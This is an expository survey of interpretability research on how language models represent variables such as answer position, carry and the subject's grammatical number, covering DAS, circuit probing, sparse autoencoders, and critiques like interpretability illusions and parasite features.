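The variable-localization track of MIB uses the same algorithms, models and input pairs for every method. Mueller and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly. They compared DAS with a method that learns a mask to select which existing coordinates to swap. These coordinates can be entries of the activation vector, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or sparse autoencoder features. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector.

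In multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter beside it. The position is an address in the sense of the previous section. If the source's correct option is fourth, swapping the position should make the model give the letter beside the *base's* fourth option. The questions in another task, RAVEL, are about a city's country, continent or language. Half of the test questions are about an attribute that wasn't swapped, so their answers should stay the same.

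The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Variable | DAS | Mask on vector entries | Mask on principal components | Mask on autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
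| Answer letter, simple questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Answer position, ARC | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |

DAS has the highest average in every row, as expected, since it is the only method here that fits its directions to the algorithm. The autoencoder features do worse than plain vector entries in all six rows. For comparison, Muratore and Mathis (2026) found in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that random subspaces score 33% for the answer position and 26% for the carry. The carry is therefore the weakest case relative to the algorithm's predictions, and DAS averaged only 31% for it in Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and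 colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may not represent it in a linear subspace.

Later work improved some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of DAS with a nonlinear function added during training. In Llama-3.1 8B, it raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to 84%, but left the carry at 53%. The paper cautions that a flexible enough method may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model. Even ordinary DAS can exaggerate effects, since swapping values along its directions often changes the output more than swapping the whole vector does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) traces this excess largely to the training objective.

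Other methods need less supervision or less computing time. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activations into regions, each with its own small subspace, without using the algorithm to find them. Its method beat the mask on vector entries in five of eight comparisons. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) matches variables to locations by comparing the effects of swaps. On the simple multiple-choice questions, *PLOT* came within 3.5 points of DAS in Gemma-2 2B, and using it to choose where to run DAS made the search about 20 times faster.

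Muratore and Mathis replaced the algorithm's answers with the model's own. With equal data and training, their method performed about as well as DAS on multiple-choice questions but worse on RAVEL. But when Gemma-2 2B had answered the source question wrongly, swaps with their method transferred the model's answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. This is consistent with the component holding whatever the model has computed, right or wrong.

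They also tested whether swapping the answer position works with labels that were not in the training data. When both questions had lowercase letters instead of capitals, every swap succeeded. Swaps from a source question with digit labels into a base question with capital letters succeeded in 92.4–95.8% of cases. But when the base question had digits, swaps succeeded only 45.3–49.3% of the time, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The subspace could supply a position whatever labels the source had, but the model did not rely on that subspace alone when the base question had digits. Subspaces trained with DAS behaved the same way.

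## Singular or plural: how models carry the number of the subject

Researchers have studied the subject's grammatical number more closely than any other candidate variable in a language model. It has only two values, and because verbs agree with their subjects, the next verb usually shows which one the model is using.

### Agreement and attractors

Agreement is harder when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", where the plural "keys" is closer to the verb than "boy". Such a noun is called an attractor because speakers sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake. A model passes the test if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go".

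Simple shortcuts work for many sentences, as this table shows.

| Start of the sentence | Correct verb | Verb that matches the nearest noun | Verb that matches the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| The men that the dog | is | is | are |

In the last row, the subject of the next verb is "the dog", as in "The men that the dog is chasing". Only the number of the verb's own subject always predicts the correct verb form. A model that scores well on all three kinds of sentence must be sensitive to that number, but it could do this with many small rules, without storing the number anywhere. Researchers therefore examine the model's internals and try to change them.

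### Erasing and reversing number in BERT

The first clear results came from BERT, an older Google model. BERT fills in blanks using the words on both sides, so researchers replace the verb with a blank and compare the probabilities of the singular and plural forms.

Lasri and colleagues tried to make BERT forget number. They trained a linear probe with weights θ to separate singular from plural nouns, then removed the part of each activation r that lies along θ:

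r' = r − (θ · r / ‖θ‖²) θ

They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until no linear probe could recover the number. This removed between 17 and 70 of BERT's 768 dimensions for nouns, depending on the layer. They did the same for the blank at the verb's position. The table gives the resulting drop in agreement accuracy, in percentage points. Layer 0 is the word vectors before any processing.

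| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

Removing equally many random directions lowered accuracy by at most 1 point after layer 0. BERT thus relies on grammatical number at the subject in the early layers and at the verb in the late ones. Most of this information evidently reaches the verb indirectly, through other words. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the blank to the subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, but blocking attention from every word to the subject lowered it by up to 40.

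The directions for number also differ between nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun directions at the blank did almost no harm, and the same was true of erasing the verb directions at the noun. The toy model with the keys and the cabinet also had this arrangement.

A model that has lost the number can only guess, but one with the number reversed should choose the wrong verb consistently. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this with the formula

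h' = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

where b₁ to bₖ are perpendicular directions that probes found at the subject, and each λ is the activation's reading along one of them. Setting α = 1 erases the readings, and α = 2 turns each into its mirror image, so that 3 becomes −3.

When Hao and Linzen reversed number at every position in layer 8 of BERT, using eight directions and α = 5, the share of correct verbs fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. Reversing it only at the subject left 57.5% correct, so by this layer other positions also encoded the number. In layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6% when they took the directions from the verb's position instead. Twenty-five versions of BERT with different random starting weights gave similar results.

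At α = 5, a reading of 3 becomes −12, which is probably well outside what BERT produces on ordinary text. Smaller values of α had a similar but weaker effect. To check whether such a large change damaged the activations in general, Hao and Linzen also applied it to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT's predictions for those words got no worse, whereas changing eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average. The subspace therefore comes close to passing the fourth test, that a swap should change the right behavior without affecting the rest. But all the sentences followed one template, with a clause between the subject and the verb.

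Within that template, the effect of reversing the subject's number depended on whether a second word also indicated it. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the main verb should be singular. Reversing the number at that word in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular because of "author", and reversing the number at "author" had no effect. Reversing it at both words had no effect either, which Hao and Linzen take as evidence that the number had spread to other positions. However, they had found the directions at nouns. If verbs encode number along different directions, as Lasri and colleagues found, the reversal may have left the number of "admires" intact. Under either explanation, a second copy of the number was enough to preserve the correct answer.

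### Removing circuits from GPT-2

Intervening on activations shows where the subject's number is represented, but doesn't identify the weights that put it there. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for those weights in two sizes of GPT-2. For each attention or MLP block, they searched for a small set of neurons whose combined output points in one direction for singular subjects and another for plural ones. They then removed those neurons and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one after phrases such as "the authors behind the assistants".

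In GPT-2 Small, removing such a circuit from the attention block of layer 6 substantially lowered accuracy, including on sentences with two attractors, which were not used in the search for the circuit. Removing random sets of the same size did not lower accuracy. The model still produced sensible text without the circuit. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model ranked "were" among its top three continuations, but without the circuit it ranked "is" above "were".

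In the larger GPT-2 Medium, Lepori and colleagues found no single circuit whose removal lowered agreement much. The only drops were small ones at the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. They suggest that several circuits may compute the number redundantly, so that the others still supply it when one is removed. Because they removed circuits one block at a time, the experiment can't distinguish redundancy from a failure to find the right circuit.

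Both models did have a bottleneck in earlier layers. Lepori and colleagues searched for neurons that register the number of the *attractor*, such as "parents" in "the farmer near the parents", and found them in the MLPs of the first two layers. Removing these neurons reduced agreement with the subject almost to chance. The neurons evidently register the number of any noun, whether or not it is the subject. A later step can copy this information, but it still has to be tied to the subject.

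The same study also raises doubts about how widely the later signal is shared. Reflexive pronouns have to match the word they refer to, as in "the consultants injured themselves". In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for this was also in the attention block of layer 6, but it overlapped very little with the circuit for verbs. A program would normally use one variable, `subject_number`, for both. Separate neurons could still write to a common direction, but the experiment provides no evidence that they do.

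### From the subject to the verb in Gemma

Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced the number's path in more detail in Gemma 2B. Their sentences had a clause after the subject, as in "The executive that embarrassed the manager", which should continue with "has", not "have". The number starts at the subject noun and then moves in three steps.

1. In the middle layers, the next words, such as "that" and "embarrassed", also receive information about the number.
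2. In layer 13, attention head 7 brings the signal to the last position. Its output varies mainly along one direction, with singular and plural subjects at opposite ends.
3. Neuron 2069 in the MLP of the same layer reads the signal, and neurons in the next few layers add to its effect on the verb.

Head 7 attends to much of the sentence rather than mainly to the subject, which makes sense if other words already carry the number, as in BERT. One head in layer 17 focuses on the subject and pushes the model toward the right verb, while another head in that layer pushes it toward the wrong one.

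The neuron can respond to both values because Gemma's MLPs differ slightly from the standard kind. Each neuron computes

n = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

where g is a nonlinear function and the two vectors w are weights. The second factor can be negative, so n can be too. At this point in the model, "singular" is a definite negative value and not merely the absence of "plural".

The same heads and neuron mattered most for Spanish sentences. The steering experiment described earlier, in which the English direction reversed the number of Spanish verbs, is the main evidence that the signal itself is the same. In one example with a singular subject, the ten most probable next words included "era", "es" and "fue" ("was" or "is"). Steering replaced them with "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were"), while common words like "de" and "en" stayed on the list. Some later components do depend on the language,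 such as a neuron in layer 17 that is active only for plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a head with a similar role in both Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the English direction changed Spanish verbs from plural to singular, but steering the opposite way only weakened the preference for singular verbs.

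### Grammatical features across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, asked how far this sharing extends. They studied 23 languages in two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama 3, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya 23, which was built for those languages. For each language, they trained probes for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense, then identified the 32 sparse autoencoder features in the middle layer that most affected each probe.

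Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and the overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya. Removing all features that mattered in at least two languages cut the Llama probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages cut it to 64%.

These probes worked on the sum of the activations at all positions in a sentence. The sum can flag that a plural noun occurs somewhere, but it has no separate place for the subject's number. Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the model's behavior by fixing a single feature at a chosen value while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation without affecting the other two. But they had to tune that value for each property and language, often beyond the range seen in ordinary text, and some translations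 broke down.

Some features also responded to more than one property. Those for "singular" and "masculine" overlapped by 40.6%, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many languages express the two together, as French does in the pronoun "il". Their study supports the idea that models use the same grammatical features across languages, but the Gemma experiments are better evidence that a model represents the number of the *subject* in the same way in two languages.

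### Plural as a mark, singular as a default

Solinsky and Pakhomov's study of Pythia-70m is the most detailed account of grammatical number in a single model. They used sparse autoencoders to look for three kinds of feature: "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". They also expected to find singular counterparts.

To measure the effect of a feature, they changed its value at the noun and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. The result is a fraction:

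strength = (score after the change − original score) / (score of the other sentence − original score)

Suppose a positive score means the model favors singular verbs, and the score is −2 for "The dogs in the park" and 2 for "The dog in the park". If removing a plural feature from "dogs" raises the score from −2 to 0.5, the strength is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. A strength of 1 means the feature accounts for the whole difference.

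The table shows the dominant plural feature in the word vectors of each of the three models tested. "Removing" the feature sets it to its singular value in a plural noun, and "adding" it sets it to its plural value in a singular noun.

| Model | Sentence type | Removing | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | The man in the park | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70m | The man that the dog sees | 0.64 | 0.21 |
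| Pythia-70m | The man that the dog | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | The man in the park | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2b | The man that the dog sees | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | The man that the dog | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | The man in the park | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | The man that the dog sees | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | The man that the dog | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that all three models mainly represent number as what linguists call a privative contrast, in which one value has a mark and the other lacks it, as English "dogs" has an -s and "dog" does not. Nearly all the number features they found among the word vectors were active for plural nouns and not for singular ones. The only exception in this comparison was one singular feature in Llama, for a single sentence type.

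Later steps in Pythia-70m fit the same picture. By default, a feature at the last position favors singular verbs, and the main effect of a plural subject is to suppress it. Features that actively promote plural verbs exist too, but they matter less. The signal takes one of three routes:

- If the subject is the last word so far, the signal is already in the right place.
- If other words follow, attention can carry it directly from the subject to the last position. Removing one plural feature from the subject moved the main "generate a plural verb" feature 75% of the way to its singular level.
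- It can also go through the word right after the subject. By default, a singular feature at that word holds back a plural-verb feature further on. A plural subject suppresses the singular feature, which releases the plural verb.

The last route is also a major source of errors. Its plural-verb feature appears at every word of the clause that follows a plural subject. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, but the feature left over from "lawyers" favors a plural one. Removing the feature from the last word eliminated much of the interference. This fails the fifth test, since the old value remains when another noun becomes the subject of the next verb.

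### Can one mark make a two-valued variable?

A single feature that marks only plural subjects can represent both singular and plural, as long as later layers treat its absence as "singular". A computer can similarly store a 1 as an electric charge and a 0 as no charge.

The difference matters when two nouns affect the reading at the verb. Suppose this reading is the sum of the contributions from the main subject and the noun in the clause. With two-sided marking, a plural noun adds 1, a singular noun adds −1, and the verb is plural if the sum is above 0. With one-sided marking, a plural noun still adds 1, but a singular noun adds nothing, and the threshold for a plural verb is 0.5.

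| Start of the sentence | Correct verb | Two-sided sum | One-sided sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyers that the minister | singular | 1 − 1 = 0, undecided | 1 + 0 = 1, plural |
| The lawyer that the ministers | plural | −1 + 1 = 0, undecided | 0 + 1 = 1, plural |

Two-sided marking makes both sentences equally hard. One-sided marking gets the first wrong and the second right, because a singular noun adds nothing to cancel an earlier "plural". Pythia-70m also does worse on the first kind. But it weighs the two nouns unequally and has some singular features in its later layers, so this sum explains the direction of the asymmetry but not its size.

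One-sided marking also makes "singular" look the same as "no subject yet". A program would need a third value, such as `None`, to tell them apart.

The lack of singular features is weak evidence about how the model itself represents number. A sparse autoencoder describes activations with as few features as possible, and its training discourages negative values. Even if a model stored −2 for singular nouns and 2 for plural ones, the autoencoder could include the −2 in its general description of nouns and add a single "plural" feature worth 4.

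The difference between removing and adding is better evidence, but it has more than one explanation. Pythia-70m has eight plural features that affect verbs after phrases like "The man that the dog sees". Their separate strengths add up to 3.60 for removal and only 0.79 for addition. This would happen if later layers required several plural marks at once, because losing any one would do much of the damage and gaining one would achieve little. In Llama, adding has the larger effect, although its number features are just as one-sided. Removing "plural" was also easier than adding it in the Gemma 2 2B steering result, which agrees with Solinsky and Pakhomov's figures for the same model and came from a method without autoencoders.

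A model may also switch from one code to the other partway through, so whether number is one-sided may depend on where in the model one looks. The signal that head 7 writes in Gemma 2B is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. A layer can produce such a signal from a one-sided mark by doubling it and subtracting 1, which turns 0 and 1 into −1 and 1.

Human languages also often treat the singular as the default. The linguist Joseph Greenberg observed in 1963 that when a language drops agreement because the verb comes before the noun, the verb is singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect the asymmetry comes from the text that people and models learn from, rather than from how either learns.

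### The subject's number is not the subject

A variable that holds only the subject's number has the same value for "keys" and "dogs". A model's choice between "is" and "are" cannot show whether it also has a variable for the subject itself, because thousands of subjects take the same verb form.

One could test whether the suspected subspace also encodes the subject's identity by swapping it between two plural subjects, such as "keys" and "dogs", and seeing what the model writes next. If the model then writes that the keys bark, the subspace holds more than number. None of the experiments here made this swap, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà's steering left most predictions other than verbs unchanged, which suggests that their direction carries little about who or what the subject is.

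At the noun itself, number and identity are harder to separate. Besides the plural feature for people and organizations mentioned earlier, Pythia-70m has one that responds mostly to objects such as "lamps" and "trucks", and another for words connected with art, religion and learning. Together these features cover many nouns, but each works for only some of them. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, a single feature dominated in all three sentence types, so larger models may have a more general mark for plural. Even a fully general mark would also appear on plural nouns that aren't the subject, so the model would still have to determine which noun the verb should agree with.

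## When a swap succeeds although the model has no such variable

A successful swap shows that changing an activation in a certain way has the predicted effect on the output, but not that the model makes any such change itself on ordinary text. A swap can succeed when the swapped direction is a mixture of two others, one that differs between the source and the base and one that affects the output, even if the model never connects the two.

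### Waking a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first value plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The input therefore affects the output only through the third value. The first value is *disconnected*, since it varies with the input but has a weight of 0 in the output. The second is *dormant*, since changing it would change the output but it is always 0.

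Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and we swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of the first two values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's output. The third value, which really carries x, is still 1, but someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the mixed direction carries x.

The argument that this also happens in language models has three premises:

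1. A swap works whenever its direction differs between the two inputs and can move the output.
2. Two unrelated directions, one disconnected and one dormant, can supply these properties separately.
3. Real models have plenty of both. An MLP in GPT-2 Small turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on its output. They form the *null space* of the MLP's output matrix.

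To test this, Makelov and colleagues chose a task that Wang and colleagues had already traced in GPT-2 Small. One prompt mentions Mary and John, then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues still used DAS, which learns the direction to swap, to look for the position signal both in this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. The base and source prompts differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John".

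The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing its null-space part.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
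| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation did not reduce the preference, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's null-space part, which cannot affect the output by itself, was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a real representation of the names' positions.

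In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine representation can also overlap the null space, because nothing forces activations to avoid the directions that the next matrix ignores. For example, they apply the null-space test to the third value in the toy network, which really carries x. The connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the way to 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

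That figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length. A swap normally uses a direction of length one, and rescaling to that length makes the output 5. But the connected part of the mixed direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test then accepts both. With or without rescaling, the test cannot tell a correct direction from an incorrect one in a network with a single output number. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, since rotating its hidden values would make the mixed direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that in GPT-2 the same rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream, which are different parts of the model.

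Wu and colleagues also deny that the MLP result was a success. GPT-2 answered 91.6% of these questions correctly, so they consider a swap that flips 4.2% of answers a null result. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often share a signal, and swaps in three components that each remove half of the preference would together reverse it.

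In their replication, Wu and colleagues got 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, so the two groups agree on where the signal is but disagree on whether the MLP result would mislead anyone. It could mislead a researcher who looks for partial contributions, but not one who requires flipped answers. In principle, the MLP could also contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they expect similar directions in every MLP that lies between two components exchanging a signal.

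In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that replaced the answer to one factual prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer to another. They fitted and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". They recommend fitting a direction to many examples and testing it on others.

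### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS can only rotate activations before it swaps coordinates. Some information, such as the days of the week, does not lie along straight directions, so one might replace the rotation with a more flexible *alignment map*, which can be any reversible function that turns an activation into new coordinates.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

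1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof in effect turns the map into a lookup table. The second assumption means that an activation identifies the input that produced it, and so the value of every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can look up the algorithm's answer for the new combination of values and return an activation that produces this answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and the first ensures that there are enough of them for every swap. The map then carries out the algorithm's reasoning, not the network. Two rival algorithms for the same task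 would both score 100%, so the score could not distinguish between them.

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training small reversible neural networks as maps. They used the task on which Geiger and colleagues had introduced DAS, judging whether two pairs of objects are alike. Linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. With nonlinear maps this difference disappeared, and scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights. Training still failed for an algorithm that stores the first object itself, where every kind of map scored near 50%.

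They also tested the task with the two names on Pythia models of four sizes. Only the two larger models learn it; the smaller ones have 31 and 70 million parameters. But nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained versions of all four. The largest model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly on that model at every stage of training.

The theorem does not cover networks that fail the task, because they violate its fifth assumption. These networks can still score high because interchange intervention accuracy counts only the outputs after a swap, which the map has helped to produce.

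The natural response is to restrict the maps. Linear maps tracked the largest Pythia model's real progress much more closely and came close to a perfect score only once training was complete. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how strict the limit should be. A linear map can miss a variable that the model represents nonlinearly, while a flexible one can create a variable that the model lacks. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to an older, unresolved debate about how complex a probe should be. Testing on new words helps somewhat, since the nonlinear maps scored poorly on sentences with names that were absent from training, as a lookup table would.

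### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which a neuron is added to a model that handles English agreement well. The neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. A swap can still make it appear that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

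Suppose the activation at the subject has two coordinates, gender and number, where negative gender means masculine and negative number means singular. The base is "The man next to the counter", at (−1, −0.5), and the source is "The woman next to the counter", at (1, −0.5). Both continue with "is". The learned direction is (1, 1)/√2, halfway between gender and number. The projection onto this direction is −1.5/√2 for the base and 0.5/√2 for the source. The difference is √2, so the swap adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base.

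| What we swap | Base after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only | (1, −0.5) | is |
| Number only | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| The learned direction | (0, 0.5) | are |

The verb becomes plural although both subjects are singular. The swap has used a difference in gender to move the activation along number.

Sutter and colleagues define a *discriminative direction* as one that separates the inputs by some property. Every input with the property has a value above a threshold d along this direction, and every other input has a value below −d. They define a *steering direction* as one that controls the output. The model gives one answer whenever the value along this direction is above a threshold t, and the other answer whenever it is below −t. A *parasite feature* is a learned variable that links a direction of each kind, although the two operate independently in the model.

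Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways are a special case, but parasite features don't need a disconnected or dormant direction. The model uses the number direction all the time, and it may use gender elsewhere to choose between "he" and "she". Removing the null-space part of the learned direction would therefore not expose the false link, and Wu and colleagues' defense of null directions doesn't apply here.

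A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, which limits how far it can move the activation. In the example, the swap changes number by half the difference in gender. If singular subjects were at −1.5 instead of −0.5, the swap would only raise the base's number to −0.5, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can read gender alone and add, say, 1.5 units of number for each unit of difference in gender. This takes the base from (−1, −1.5) to (1, 1.5), well into the plural region.

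The strength s of this link must satisfy two conditions. A swap between the two groups moves the activation by more than 2d × s along the steering direction, which has to be enough to carry any input across. A swap within one group should not change the answer, so it must move the activation by less than the distance to the nearest threshold. For perpendicular directions, this gives

(max + t) / 2d < s < gap / spread

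where max is the largest reading along the steering direction, gap is the smallest distance between any reading and a steering threshold, and spread is the largest difference within one group along the discriminative direction. A suitable s exists whenever the groups are compact and far apart. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can then always produce the parasite feature. They also prove a version for rotations, which requires the groups to be farther apart.

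They then looked for the false link between gender and number in real models. Using 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects, they trained swaps to produce singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women, and tested them on 50 new pairs. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than DAS. It had a strong effect in most layers of pythia-1b. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, it shifted the odds between the verb forms by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for plain DAS. In GPT-2 Medium, plain DAS did just as well as their map, with a factor of about 12, so it can also find parasite features.

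The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case than gender determining a verb's number, because the carry is a plausible variable. DAS had matched the carry with at most 65% accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, and the more flexible map raised this sharply. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11, which has no carry, as the source, the swap changed the output from 91 to 81, the expected result without the carry.

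But the same method could also give the carry effects unrelated to carrying. Sutter and colleagues retrained the map to change the sum by 7 instead of 10, so that the same swap should give 84. The method worked for 7 and every other number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Addition doesn't link the carry to a change of 7, so the map must have created that link. Success with 10 is therefore not evidence for or against the model using the carry in this way, and Sutter and colleagues allow that the model may represent the carry nonlinearly.

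### What each check can rule out

Testing on new words exposes a direction that works for only one pair of facts or a map that has memorized names, but not parasite features. Sutter and colleagues showed this with sentences like "The movie was excellent and pleasant. Overall, the sentiment is". They trained a map in Llama-3.1 8B to make words about food lead to "negative" and words about entertainment lead to "positive", regardless of the adjectives. With nouns and adjectives that were absent from training, the swap still raised the ratio of the target label's probability to the other label's by a factor of about 37. A direction that separates food from entertainment works for new nouns, so a false link from that direction to sentiment also works for them.

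A better way to catch parasite features is to test the input side and the output side separately. The input-side test swaps between inputs that have the same value of the supposed variable but differ in another respect. If the direction (1, 1)/√2 were proposed as a variable for the subject's number, swapping a man for a woman would expose the mistake, because the verb would change when it should not.

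One can check the output side by moving the activation along each direction separately. Sutter and colleagues did this by placing activations at points throughout the two-dimensional space their map had learned. In pythia-1b, male and female subjects were separated along one diagonal, while the verb changed only along the other. Addition showed the same pattern. When they instead trained the map on actual subject-verb number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced verbs of the same number.

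Removing the suspected variable tests whether the model needs it. Llama's accuracy on addition was 98.8% without the two dimensions found for the carry using the map, and 99.1% both for the intact model and with two random dimensions removed. The model therefore probably doesn't rely on the two carry dimensions, though other components can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Finally, one can expose dormant pathways by checking whether a swap produces activations that also occur on ordinary text. In the toy network, the swap动 moved the second value to 2, although it is 0 for every input. In GPT-2, the swap along the MLP direction pushed the MLP's output outside its normal range. But a parasite feature can pass this check. The linear map in the gender example moved the base to (1, 1.5), where an ordinary plural noun like "women" could lie. An unusual activation is also not always a problem,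 because a change confined to the null space doesn't affect the output.

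## Which noun is the subject, and who did what to whom

It is hard to test for a variable that represents the subject itself, and not just its grammatical number, because "subject" has several meanings, and in most simple sentences they all apply to the same noun.

### Subjects, agents and facts

The *grammatical subject* of an English sentence is the phrase that its verb agrees with. The *agent* is whoever performs the action, and the *patient* is whoever undergoes it. Linguists call agent and patient thematic or semantic roles. Studies of factual recall use "subject" for the entity that a fact concerns, wherever it appears in the sentence. What a sentence is *about* is a separate property that depends on context. If someone asks what happened to the tiger, "The panther punched it" is about the tiger.

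| Text | Grammatical subject | Agent | Subject of the fact | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger was punched by the panther. | the tiger | the panther | – | usually the tiger |
| It is raining. | it | none | – | the weather |
| Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Eiffel's company | Eiffel's company | the Eiffel Tower | the company or the tower |

The "it" in "It is raining" doesn't refer to anything, yet the verb agrees with it. A variable for the grammatical subject would have to hold "it", while a variable for the agent should be empty. Changing each variable should also have a different effect. In "The tiger was punched by the boxer", changing the grammatical subject to "tigers" should turn "was" into "were", whereas changing the agent should change the answer to "Who threw the punch?" A researcher who uses only sentences whose subject is also the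 agent can't tell the two variables apart.

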